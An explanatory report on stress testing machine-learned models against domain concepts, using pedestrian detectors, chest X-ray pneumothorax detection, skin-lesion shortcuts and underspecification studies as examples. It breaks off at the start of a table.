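# Stress testing machine-learned models against domain concepts

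## What held-out accuracy measures and what a concept stress test asks

A concept stress test checks whether a trained machine-learning model meets one specific requirement of its field. For example, a pedestrian detector has to detect someone in a wheelchair, and a hospital model that predicts the risk of death has to raise its estimate when a patient almost stops breathing. Developers usually judge a model by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on data set aside from the same source as the training data. Because this is an average, it can be high even when the model fails on a small part of the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) observed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that stress tests were becoming part of the standards of evidence in medicine, economics, public policy and epidemiology.

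### Training, validation and test data

Most of the models this report covers come from supervised learning. Developers collect inputs, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and run an algorithm that searches for a rule, called the model, that maps inputs to labels.

In an invented example, a company drives camera cars through one city and keeps 60,000 images, taken far enough apart that no two show the same scene. Its staff label each image "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and the company wants a detector that labels new images as the staff would. (Real detectors also draw a box around each person.) The developers randomly split the images into a training set of 42,000, a validation set of 9,000 and a test set of 9,000.

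The algorithm fits the model to the training set, so the model's score there is a poor guide to how it will do on other data. In *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that copies the label of the most similar training example. It makes no errors on the training set, because the example most similar to each one is itself. Developers then use the validation set to choose between versions trained with different settings. The winner's validation score is also too high, since some of its lead was luck with those particular images. Only data that played no part in fitting or choosing give a fair score. Seldin points out that developers who see the test score, dislike it and switch to another kind of model have used the test set for selection, whatever they call it. Public benchmarks use the same split. *The emerging science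 of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the practice as "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

The fairness of the test score depends on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every example, in all three sets and in later use, comes from the same source with the same fixed probabilities. If an image from the camera cars has a one-in-ten chance of showing a cyclist, so does an image from a customer's car. "Independent" means that knowing one example doesn't help predict the next. Under this assumption, test images are interchangeable with future images, so the expected average score is the same on both.

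Let P be the distribution of input-label pairs (X, Y), let f be the model, and let ℓ be a loss, which for plain accuracy equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss over pairs from P is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. A test set of n examples gives the estimate R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), and held-out accuracy is 1 − R̂(f). Suppose the invented detector answers 8,820 of its 9,000 test images correctly, which is 98%. The standard error of that figure is about 0.15 percentage points, so the company knows fairly precisely how often the detector will be right on more images of the same kind. The accuracy would be the same whichever 180 images the detector got wrong.

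Both halves of the assumption fail easily in practice. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, describe 600 short brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, these count as 30 independent units, and a random split of the recordings puts data from the same person in both the training and held-out sets. The invented company would have had this problem with consecutive frames from one drive. Repeating such a split many times can make the estimate stable, but it still doesn't measure accuracy on new people. Even a careful split doesn't help if the whole dataset differs from the data the model will be used on. Baygin and colleagues call the estimate meaningful only when the held-out data reasonably represent the target population.

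### Domain concepts

A domain concept is a category, condition or relation that people in the field recognise and that the model must handle correctly. Wheelchair users are an obvious one for a pedestrian detector. *PMMA*, a paper presenting a dataset of people with mobility aids (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), notes that well-known driving datasets such as KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes sort road users into broad classes like pedestrians, cars and cyclists, without marking who uses a wheelchair, walker or cane. A developer with only those labels cannot count the wheelchair users or score the detector on them separately. In the invented test set, 45 of the 9,000 images show a wheelchair user, but no label records it.

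For a sentiment classifier, a model that judges whether a text is favourable, negation is a domain concept because "not" can reverse the verdict. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) searched a validation set of Amazon product reviews for "not" and "n't" and found one or the other in 51.6% of the reviews. Words such as "refuse" and "doubt", which shift the meaning less openly, appeared in 4.5%. Yang and colleagues found the broad negation group too similar to the whole dataset to be very informative. A review can also contain "not" without its verdict depending on the word, so a concept needs a tighter definition than a keyword.

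In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care measurements. They used the usual split of 70% of the records for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Any doctor would insist that such a model account for bradypnea, or abnormally slow breathing. Pias and colleagues point out that a test set of this size, drawn from data in which only 13.2% of patients died, is likely to contain few cases of many critical conditions. The held-out score may therefore reflect very little of how the model performs in the situations for which a hospital would want it.

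Researchers have not agreed on terminology. Yang and colleagues use "capability" for a fine-grained specification of the behaviour people expect from a model, and they also use "functionalities". Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, a method for testing vision models, use "semantic feature" for any attribute of a scene that a person can interpret and that affects how the scene is perceived. This term is broader than "domain concept" because it covers both the presence of the car ahead, which a driving model should take into account, and the car's colour, which it should ignore.

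### Three designs for a stress test

A stress test evaluates a model on inputs chosen or made to check one stated expectation about its behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "contract" for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test can show to be false. On their account, held-out evaluation also checks a contract, but a very general one about aggregate performance on future data from P, whereas a stress test checks a narrower one. Mozumder and colleagues write such narrower contracts as a precondition and a postcondition: for every input x, if φₓ(x) holds, then φᵧ(N(x)) must hold, where N(x) is the model's output. For the invented detector, the precondition might be "the image shows a wheelchair user in plain view" and the postcondition "the answer is *pedestrian*".

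A test case is an input paired with the output it should produce, or a relation that should hold between several outputs. The test cases for one concept form a concept suite. Failures can refute the contract, but a clean run only means that this suite did not refute it.

D'Amour and colleagues set out three designs for stress tests, which they needed to study underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that have equal held-out accuracy but behave differently elsewhere.

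A stratified evaluation compares parts of an existing test set. The tester picks a feature A, such as whether the person in the image uses a wheelchair, forms the slices D′ₐ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : Aᵢ = a}, one for each value a, and scores the model on each slice separately. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) applies this design to real pedestrian detectors, comparing the share of pedestrians they miss across body poses and hidden joints. The detectors missed significantly more pedestrians when any joint was hidden, and hidden ankles, knees and hips were the most problematic, typically when the person stood behind something low and wide such as a car. Pedestrians with straight elbows were three times as frequent in the data as the comparison group, yet the detectors missed them more often, so rarity alone cannot explain every weak slice. The design takes little work if someone has already recorded A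 and the slice holds enough examples.

A shifted evaluation replaces the test distribution P with a different distribution P′ and measures the average score again. One way is to apply a transformation T to each input and keep the label, so the test set consists of pairs (T(x), y). ImageNet-C, a standard test of image classifiers, does this by adding noise. Another way is to collect new data under a different protocol or with a different instrument. The invented company could send its cars out in the rain, or gather street scenes in which every pedestrian uses a wheelchair. The result is still an average, and if it fell from 98% to 91% in a rainy second city, the company could not tell whether the rain or the city caused the drop.

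A contrastive evaluation avoids that ambiguity by working on single examples. Its unit is a matched set, which contains an input and edited versions of it that differ only in a stated respect. The set is written zᵢ = (Tⱼ(xᵢ)), with one member for each transformation Tⱼ in a chosen family. The score measures how the outputs within a set relate to each other. Mozumder and colleagues started from road images on which a driving model obeyed a rule drawn from Virginia's driving code, which forbids accelerating when another vehicle is within ten metres in front in the same lane. They then used an image generator to change the colour of the vehicle ahead. This edit is label-preserving, meaning that it should not change the correct answer, but the model consistently broke the rule when the vehicle was blue, green or teal.

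A stress test can also check that a prediction changes when it should. Pias and colleagues took records of patients with healthy readings, replaced one vital sign over the whole 48 hours with values around a chosen level, and left the others unchanged. The predicted risk should rise as the altered sign moves into a dangerous range. One of their models, a neural network that processes each vital sign separately before combining them, did not recognise very slow breathing at all. For very fast breathing, it gave a mean risk of 0.05, below the 0.22 threshold for a high-risk prediction. This model was right in 22.4% of all critical cases with a single altered sign, while a second neural network and a plain logistic regression were each right in just under 38%. These results show that the models had not learned to treat some extreme readings as dangerous in themselves. The percentages do not predict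 performance on a ward, because a real patient who breathes that badly for two days would seldom keep every other sign normal.

### The comparison with software testing

Software engineers routinely state an expectation and then try to break it. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue that machine learning practitioners test average behaviour, whereas software engineers also test specified conditions and corner cases. A programmer writing a unit test isolates a small piece of code, picks inputs that might break it, and specifies the correct output in advance. A held-out test set also consists of input-output pairs, but nobody picked them for a reason, and often nobody looks at which ones failed. The average gives every example, context and kind of error the same weight. Missing a stop sign on an empty road lowers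 a detector's accuracy as much as missing one at a crossing full of cyclists, and a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the remaining 1%. Rostamzadeh and colleagues add that evaluation in the field was once broader, citing a 1986 proposal for testing language systems on both a random sample and a set of rewordings of the same sentence. They attribute the later narrowing to the success of statistical methods in the 1990s.

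The paper is a position paper without experiments, and part of its complaint can be addressed within the standard framework by using a loss that weights some errors more than others. Seldin's example is a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000 for the fire brigade. But a loss of this form depends only on the model's answer and the label. If the label is "pedestrian" for both, missing a wheelchair user adds the same loss as missing a jogger, and a concept with no examples in the test set adds nothing to the total, however heavily its errors are weighted. Reweighting errors therefore does not remove the need to choose test cases.

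A concept stress test needs a different pass mark from a conventional software test. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the two kinds of system are developed. Programmers build conventional software by deduction from rules, so a single input-output pair that violates the specification is a bug. A learned model generalises from observations, and its developers expect it to make occasional mistakes. One missed wheelchair user does not by itself show that the detector handles wheelchair users worse than anyone else. The tester therefore reports a failure rate, the share of cases in a concept suite on which the model does not meet the expectation. On the single-sign cases of Pias and colleagues, the failure rates were roughly 62% for two models and 78% for the third, too high to count as occasional mistakes. At 3% or 4%, someone has to decide how much failure is acceptable for the application.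 The failure rate is also an average over a suite that someone designed, so easy cases can lower it, just as they can raise held-out accuracy.

### Adversarial attacks and image corruption

Concept tests are easy to confuse with the better-known adversarial examples. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of tests for language models (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), separates stress tests from adversarial examples, which in the original sense are images with changes too small for a person to see that make a model's performance drop sharply. An attacker looks for any input that defeats the model, while a concept tester starts from something the field requires, and the difference being tested can be obvious to everybody, like that between a walking person and a wheelchair user. The techniques can overlap. Pias and colleagues produced 12 of their cases by following the direction in which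 the model's error grew fastest, much as an attacker would, but each result was the record of a visibly deteriorating patient, which a doctor could read and label.

Generic corruption means blur, noise or altered brightness applied to every image regardless of what it shows. ImageNet-C, which applies such corruptions, is therefore a stress test of the shifted kind but not a concept test. The invented detector might keep nearly all of its accuracy on blurred images and still miss wheelchair users in both blurred and sharp ones. Weather is a borderline case. Mozumder and colleagues also tested a model that finds big rocks in images from NASA's Mars rovers, and it failed when they added a dust storm, a condition absent from the available data. A dust storm degrades an image much as artificial noise does, but it counts as a domain concept because people who plan rover drives would list it among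 the conditions to prepare for.

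## How a high held-out score can hide a failed concept

A model can fail a domain concept and still get a high held-out score if the concept is rare in the test set or missing from it, or if the labels are too coarse to separate the concept from easier cases. The model may also get correct answers from a feature that accompanies the label in the training and test data but not in actual use. These causes often occur together, and several of them affect the best-studied example, the detection of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

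### Rare concepts

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. Divide the test set into slices that do not overlap and that together cover every image. If slice a holds a share wₐ of the images and the model's accuracy on that slice is accₐ, then

acc = Σₐ wₐ · accₐ, where the weights wₐ add up to 1.

Suppose the invented company tests a later version of its pedestrian detector on a new set of 10,000 images. The detector classifies 9,600 of them correctly, which is 96%. Fifty of the images show a wheelchair user, and it gets only 20 of those right. On everything else it is right 9,580 times out of 9,950, or 96.28%. The weighted sum is

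0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 96.28% = 0.2% + 95.8% = 96%.

If the detector were as accurate on wheelchair users as it is overall, it would get 48 of the 50 right. That is 28 more correct images, which would raise the score by 0.28 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval around 96% has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 10,000), or 0.38 points, so the gain is smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Missing all 50 wheelchair users would lower the score by at most half a point.

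Comparing two detectors on the same images is more sensitive, because the random choice of images affects both. If a second detector differed from the first only in getting those 28 images right, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05 points. The company could then be confident that the second detector was better, but it still would not know that wheelchair users accounted for the improvement.

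The weights are each slice's share of the test set, and these shares can be quite different where the model is used. On a hospital campus where one image in ten shows a wheelchair user, the same two slice accuracies would give an overall accuracy of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 96.28%, or 90.7%.

A model can score 97% on a test without detecting any of the cases it is meant to find. After placing a catheter in a large vein, intensive-care doctors take a chest X-ray, partly to rule out a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and makes it collapse. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* (Theocharidou, Tsinaris and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models that accept images, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, on 183 such X-rays from a hospital in Thessaloniki. Only five of the X-rays showed signs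 of a pneumothorax. Every model answered "no" every time, so each was right in 97.3% of cases. Four experienced doctors had almost the same average accuracy, but they found about 65% of the positive cases. Five positives are too few to estimate how often these models would miss a pneumothorax elsewhere, and their makers have since released newer models.

### Concepts missing from the test data

If no test image shows the concept, it has zero weight in the score, so the score is the same however the model would handle it. Collecting more images from the same source helps when the concept is rare, since 100,000 images from the invented city would include about 500 wheelchair users. If the source never produces images of the concept, a larger test set narrows the confidence interval and makes the company more certain of the score, but the score still doesn't measure how the model handles the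 concept.

Public medical datasets have gaps of this kind. HAM10000, the most widely used collection for classifying skin lesions, contains 10,015 images, mostly of light skin, from a clinic in Austria and a practice in Australia. A random split produces a test set with the same imbalance. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) measures performance on darker skin with a separate set of 100 images assembled from another archive.

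A large test set can also contain very few of the cases that matter. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used a Spanish collection with 21,770 X-rays in the test set. Only 82 showed a pneumothorax, and only four of those came from one of the two makes of scanner, so any estimate of how well a model detects pneumothorax on that make is based on four images.

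### Labels that are too coarse

Some concepts are common in the test set but unlabelled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data in which one label covers several unrecognised groups of cases. A specialist could tell the groups apart, but the score combines their results, so a model may do badly on one group without anyone noticing.

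The main example comes from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 findings. A radiologist on the research team looked through the errors of an existing neural network and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set as having a drain or not.

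The team scored the network by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected those patients.

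A hospital most needs to find the patients without a drain. A drain means that a doctor has already diagnosed and treated the pneumothorax, after which it is usually harmless, while an untreated one can kill. A hospital that bought this network because of its overall score would get a tool that works best on patients who have already been treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model can do badly on common groups as well as rare ones. A network for hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, which were both rare and hard to see. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", however, the model did best on the rarest of three groups. The AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware, which made up 11%, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Worn joints are harder to see than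 hardware, and the original labels marked only 60% of the images with joint disease as abnormal. Such label errors distort training, and they also distort the test, because a model that correctly spots joint disease in an image labelled "normal" is scored as wrong.

Later studies of chest drains have had mostly consistent results. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) trained a simple classifier on top of each of eight large pre-trained image models. Their AUCs for pneumothorax ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. Among the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, two of the models detected more than 95% of those with a visible chest tube, but all eight did no better than guessing on those without one. Retraining the whole network helped, but the best reported detection rate without a tube was only 72%.

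Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for the MedCLIP model, with an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without. This is weaker evidence against reliance on drains than it looks, because the test set splits both positive and negative images by whether they show a drain. If each AUC compares positives and negatives from the same group, the presence of a drain cannot help the model tell them apart, and even a model that relied heavily on drains might show only a small gap. The drain labels for the negative images also came from another model, and three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected were labeled "no drain" but contained one.

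### Shortcuts that raise the score

The chest drain is also a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Rarity and coarse labels limit how much a failure lowers the score, but a shortcut raises the score because a random split puts the same pattern into the test set.

For example, the violet surgical ink that dermatologists sometimes use to mark suspicious lesions can make a neural network misclassify harmless moles. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas and 107 harmless moles, with and without ink, and then cropped the ink out of the marked images. The network raised false alarms on 17 of the 107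 moles without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity (the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared) fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. On the cropped images it raised only three false alarms. This was fewer than on the unmarked photographs, so other features of the surrounding skin may also have caused false alarms, or the network may simply do better with a closer view.

Winkler and colleagues suspected that ink had appeared mostly on melanomas in the training images, but outsiders could not check this because the training data are proprietary. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, recreated the effect while studying ways to remove it. They started with a public set of 35,574 images, removed the harmless lesions with ink, and duplicated the melanomas with ink until their own network showed a similar bias. A link between ink and melanoma in the training data is thus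 enough to cause the failure, but this does not prove that it did so in the commercial product.

Bayes' rule shows why the held-out score rewards such a feature. Let L be the appearance of the lesion itself, let S = 1 mean that there is ink, and let Y = 1 mean melanoma. Then

P(Y=1 | L, S=1) / P(Y=0 | L, S=1) = [P(Y=1 | L) / P(Y=0 | L)] × [P(S=1 | L, Y=1) / P(S=1 | L, Y=0)].

The last factor is how many times more common ink is on melanomas than on harmless lesions of the same appearance. If this ratio is above 1, a model that uses ink will get more of the borderline images right in both the training and test sets. The same holds for the invented detector if zebra crossings are four times as common in images with a pedestrian as in images without one. For a blurred shape with a 50% chance of being a person, a crossing in the picture raises the probability to 80%. Learning this makes the detector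 more accurate on the test set, but also more likely to miss someone who crosses elsewhere.

D'Amour and colleagues add that the doctor who drew the ink may have known something that the image does not show. If so, the best possible score on such data requires using the ink. But a diagnostic model is supposed to contribute to the doctor's judgement, so marks that record that judgement may not be present when the model is used. Any model with the best possible test score will have this failure, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural to distinguish it from failures that differ between identically trained models.

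Skin images contain other shortcuts. Attia and Mukherjee list the rulers doctors place beside worrying lesions, the dark corners that differ between devices and so between clinics, and the tone of the surrounding healthy skin. They cite an earlier experiment in which a classifier trained on images with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance. In their own work, they trained a model on images that kept each lesion but replaced the skin around it with synthetic skin of varying tone. Accuracy stayed the same, while errors due to the background fell to almost a quarter. The model did not need the shortcut to score well, and one could not tell from the score which model relied on it.

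It can take someone who knows the field to notice a shortcut. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio et al., 2026), an AI coding agent built a pneumothorax classifier, and a clinician pointed out that it might rely on chest drains. The agent then trained a separate drain detector and used its output to reduce the classifier's dependence on drains, which fell from 0.53 to 0.07 on the paper's correlation measure. The AUC on images without drains rose in all five patient groups tested, in one from 0.701 to 0.898. The finished model detected 68% of pneumothoraces on images without a drain but only 55% on images with one. A test set in which most positive patients have drains would therefore understate how well this model works for patients without drains, who are the ones who need it.

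### An audit of vision-language models

Medical vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words, can report on many diagnoses, and developers usually compare them by accuracy averaged across all of them. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five open models. They drew images from ChestX-ray14 to fill a grid of two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and two labels (finding present or absent). Each of the 84 cells had 72 images, giving 6,048 questions. Every finding had 432 positive and 432 negative images, with the same mix of ages and sexes. Each question asked whether one finding was present and required an answer beginning with "Yes" or "No".

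One of the five models, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to 98.6% of the questions, so Kale and Bajwa left it out of the finding-by-finding comparison. The table gives the overall accuracy of the other four and their recall, the share of positive images on which they answered "yes".

| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on all questions** | 69.8% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 51.8% |
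| **Recall by finding** | | | | |
| Atelectasis (airless lung tissue) | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (hazy patches) | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| Mass | 46.1% | 61.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Nodule (small round spot) | 43.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

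Neither HuatuoGPT-Vision nor Qwen2.5-VL detected any of the 432 pneumothoraces. Their written explanations did not reveal the failure, because they described the signs of a collapsed lung in correct medical language and then stated that these were absent.

The paper's title doesn't quite fit these two models, because their overall accuracy of 52% or 53% is already a warning. Half of the questions had the answer "yes", so guessing would score 50%. The average is more misleading about the two better models. MedGemma leads Lingshu by almost eight points overall but misses far more pneumothoraces. An average over seven findings could also hide a complete failure in a stronger model, which would still score 84% if it were 90% accurate on six findings and guessed on the seventh. The problem is worse when the test set keeps the natural proportions of "yes" and "no" answers. In the part of ChestX-ray14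 that Pedersen and colleagues used for training, 3.1% of the images showed a pneumothorax, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 97% of the time.

Kale and Bajwa ruled out several simpler explanations. Qwen2.5-VL detected no pneumothorax with any of four wordings of the question. Neither failing model detected any pneumothorax in a set of 100 positive images at full resolution, or in the 210 images where it was the only finding. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters detected 19 of the 432 cases.

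They repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, a separate collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. They again sampled 432 positive and 432 negative images. HuatuoGPT-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and MedVLM-R1 found none of the pneumothoraces, including the 144 largest. Lingshu found 86.1%, with false alarms on 25.0% of the negatives, and MedGemma found 47.0%, with false alarms on 4.9%.

The outlines show whether a pneumothorax is really there, which the labels of ChestX-ray14, extracted from written reports, do not. Chest tubes remain a concern, although Kale and Bajwa take the replication to remove it. In a balanced sample of the same collection, Li and colleagues found tubes in about 74% of the positive images and 11% of the negative ones, so Lingshu's 86% may partly reflect the tubes. The zeros are unaffected, since the failing models missed the pneumothoraces with or without tubes.

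The failing models still held some information about the condition. Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity just before the model answered on the SIIM-ACR images. The classifier separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.746 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 0.716 for Qwen2.5-VL. AUC measures only ranking, so it can be well above chance for a system that always answers "no", and a developer who reported only the AUC would miss the failure.

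### What better aggregate scores can repair

The obvious remedy is to report per-class recall and worst-slice accuracy as well. Per-class recall is the share of examples with each label that the model gets right, and worst-slice accuracy is the lowest accₐ of any slice. Both remove the weights that let good results on a common slice hide failures on a rare one. Worst-slice accuracy would give the invented detector a score of 40% instead of 96%, provided that someone had labelled the wheelchair users. Recall for pneumothorax would have exposed the failures in both Thessaloniki and the vision-language audit.

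Recall has to be read alongside specificity. MedGemma had 94.7% recall on atelectasis, but it also falsely detected atelectasis in 68% of the images without it. Kale and Bajwa therefore recommend reporting both recall and specificity for every finding, on balanced cases.

Worst-slice accuracy can understate a model's performance, because small slices give noisy estimates and the lowest of many is often low partly by chance. If a detector were right 96% of the time on each of 50 separate slices, with 50 images per slice, there would be a 92% chance that at least one slice scored 90% or lower. A low minimum is therefore a reason to collect more cases of that kind before concluding that the model has failed the concept. The invented test gives clearer evidence of failure. With 20 correct out of 50, the 95% interval for wheelchair users runs from about 28% to 54%, far below the overall score.

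These scores cannot test a concept that is missing from the test set, because there is no slice to score. They can also miss failures when labels are coarse. Recall for pneumothorax averages over patients with and without drains, and worst-slice accuracy covers only the slices someone has defined. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider it impractical to label every possible subgroup, and note that a new treatment can make any list out of date. Automatic searches for weak slices can suggest candidates, but a person still has to recognise what the images have in common.

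A test set can reveal a shortcut only if it contains cases where the shortcut points to the wrong label. With enough images of harmless moles that have ink beside them, a tester could score those images separately and see the false alarms. If almost all the ink is beside melanomas, there are too few such images, and averaging the existing ones differently won't help. Winkler and colleagues created the missing cases by drawing on the skin around 107 harmless moles and photographing them again.

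## Whether held-out accuracy predicts stress test results

Stress tests that involve drawing on skin and photographing it again take time, and there is a serious argument that most developers can do without them. Models with higher held-out accuracy usually do better on other data too. If this were always true, a developer who wanted a model that works well in unfamiliar conditions could choose the one with the highest held-out accuracy without running stress tests.

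### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for this view comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), who trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line*. They scored each model on held-out data and on a test set from a different distribution, then plotted one accuracy against the other. The models included nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and large neural networks. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, they rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the region near 100%. On the rescaled axes the models fell close to a straight line,

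Φ⁻¹(acc′) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc) + b,

where acc is held-out accuracy and acc′ is accuracy on the shifted data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | A new test set made in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
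| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | A new test set made in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region only | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from fixed cameras | Cameras at new locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs from fixed cameras | Cameras at new locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

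The satellite result counts against the view that worst-slice scores always need a separate test, since the line held there for the worst-performing region. Longer training, more training data and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes to the image, offers some support. Larger models lost less accuracy, but in one family of models their better held-out accuracy explained the gain. After controlling for held-out accuracy, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.36.

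Even if the results fit a line perfectly, a developer cannot predict how well a model will do without knowing which line applies. Suppose two versions of the invented pedestrian detector have held-out accuracies of 96% and 98%, and that a = 0.8. If b = −0.3, they score 86% and 91% in a second city. If b = −1.2, they score 58% and 67%. The second version is better either way, but the company cannot know which line applies until it has tested some detectors in the second city. Those tests would give only the average accuracy over all the city's images, which may contain very few wheelchair users.

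Miller and colleagues also reported shifts where accuracy on the new data had no clear linear relationship with held-out accuracy. In Camelyon17, models classify tissue images from several hospitals by whether they contain tumour. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a hospital absent from the training data. For CIFAR-10 images with plain random noise added, a linear fit between the two accuracies had an R² of only 0.44, but using noise with the same covariance as the images raised it to 0.93.

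Their mathematical model helps to show which shifts to worry about. Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1, and changes σ to γσ. For a linear classifier with weight vector θ, the two accuracies then satisfy

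Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The last term measures how much of the shift lies along the classifier's weights. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed weight vector, so the term nearly vanishes and all classifiers lie on one line. The term does not vanish if someone who knows the classifiers chooses Δ to lower their accuracy. A concept test can fall between these cases. The tester need not know the model, but if many models have learned to use chest drains as a cue, a test on patients without drains shifts the data in a direction that affects their predictions.

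### Retraining with a different random seed

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues studied this question by comparing models with the same held-out accuracy. Their simplest example of underspecification is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, if each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.4 and D = 5 and when β = 0.3 and D = 10, so both forecasts fit the early counts equally well. But in the standard model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 30% with the second.

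A neural network has far more adjustable values than this, and its training data may not determine many of them. To find out whether this matters in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which can set the network's starting weights. After checking that the held-out scores were nearly equal, they stress tested every version and examined how much the stress scores varied, whether held-out scores predicted the variation, and whether the models differed systematically.

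Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet had an average held-out accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Sampling error on 50,000 images would be only about 0.2 points, so the copies differed in how they handled pixelation. They differed much less on brightened images, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Training had made the copies handle brightening fairly consistently but left their handling of pixelation to chance, and nobody could have predicted this difference from held-out accuracy.

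Pixelation is a generic corruption, but two of their other experiments come closer to testing domain concepts. The first used ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Scores tend to vary more on small test sets, and the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. However, the extra variation was still unlikely to be due to chance after accounting for the difference in size (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave equally reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed on the new camera.

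In the second experiment, D'Amour and colleagues scored ten versions of a skin-condition classifier separately by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The versions' accuracies varied more within some skin types than overall. Because some groups were small, the researchers used a permutation test. They shuffled the skin types among the images many times and measured how much accuracy varied across the ten versions in the resulting random groups.

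| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
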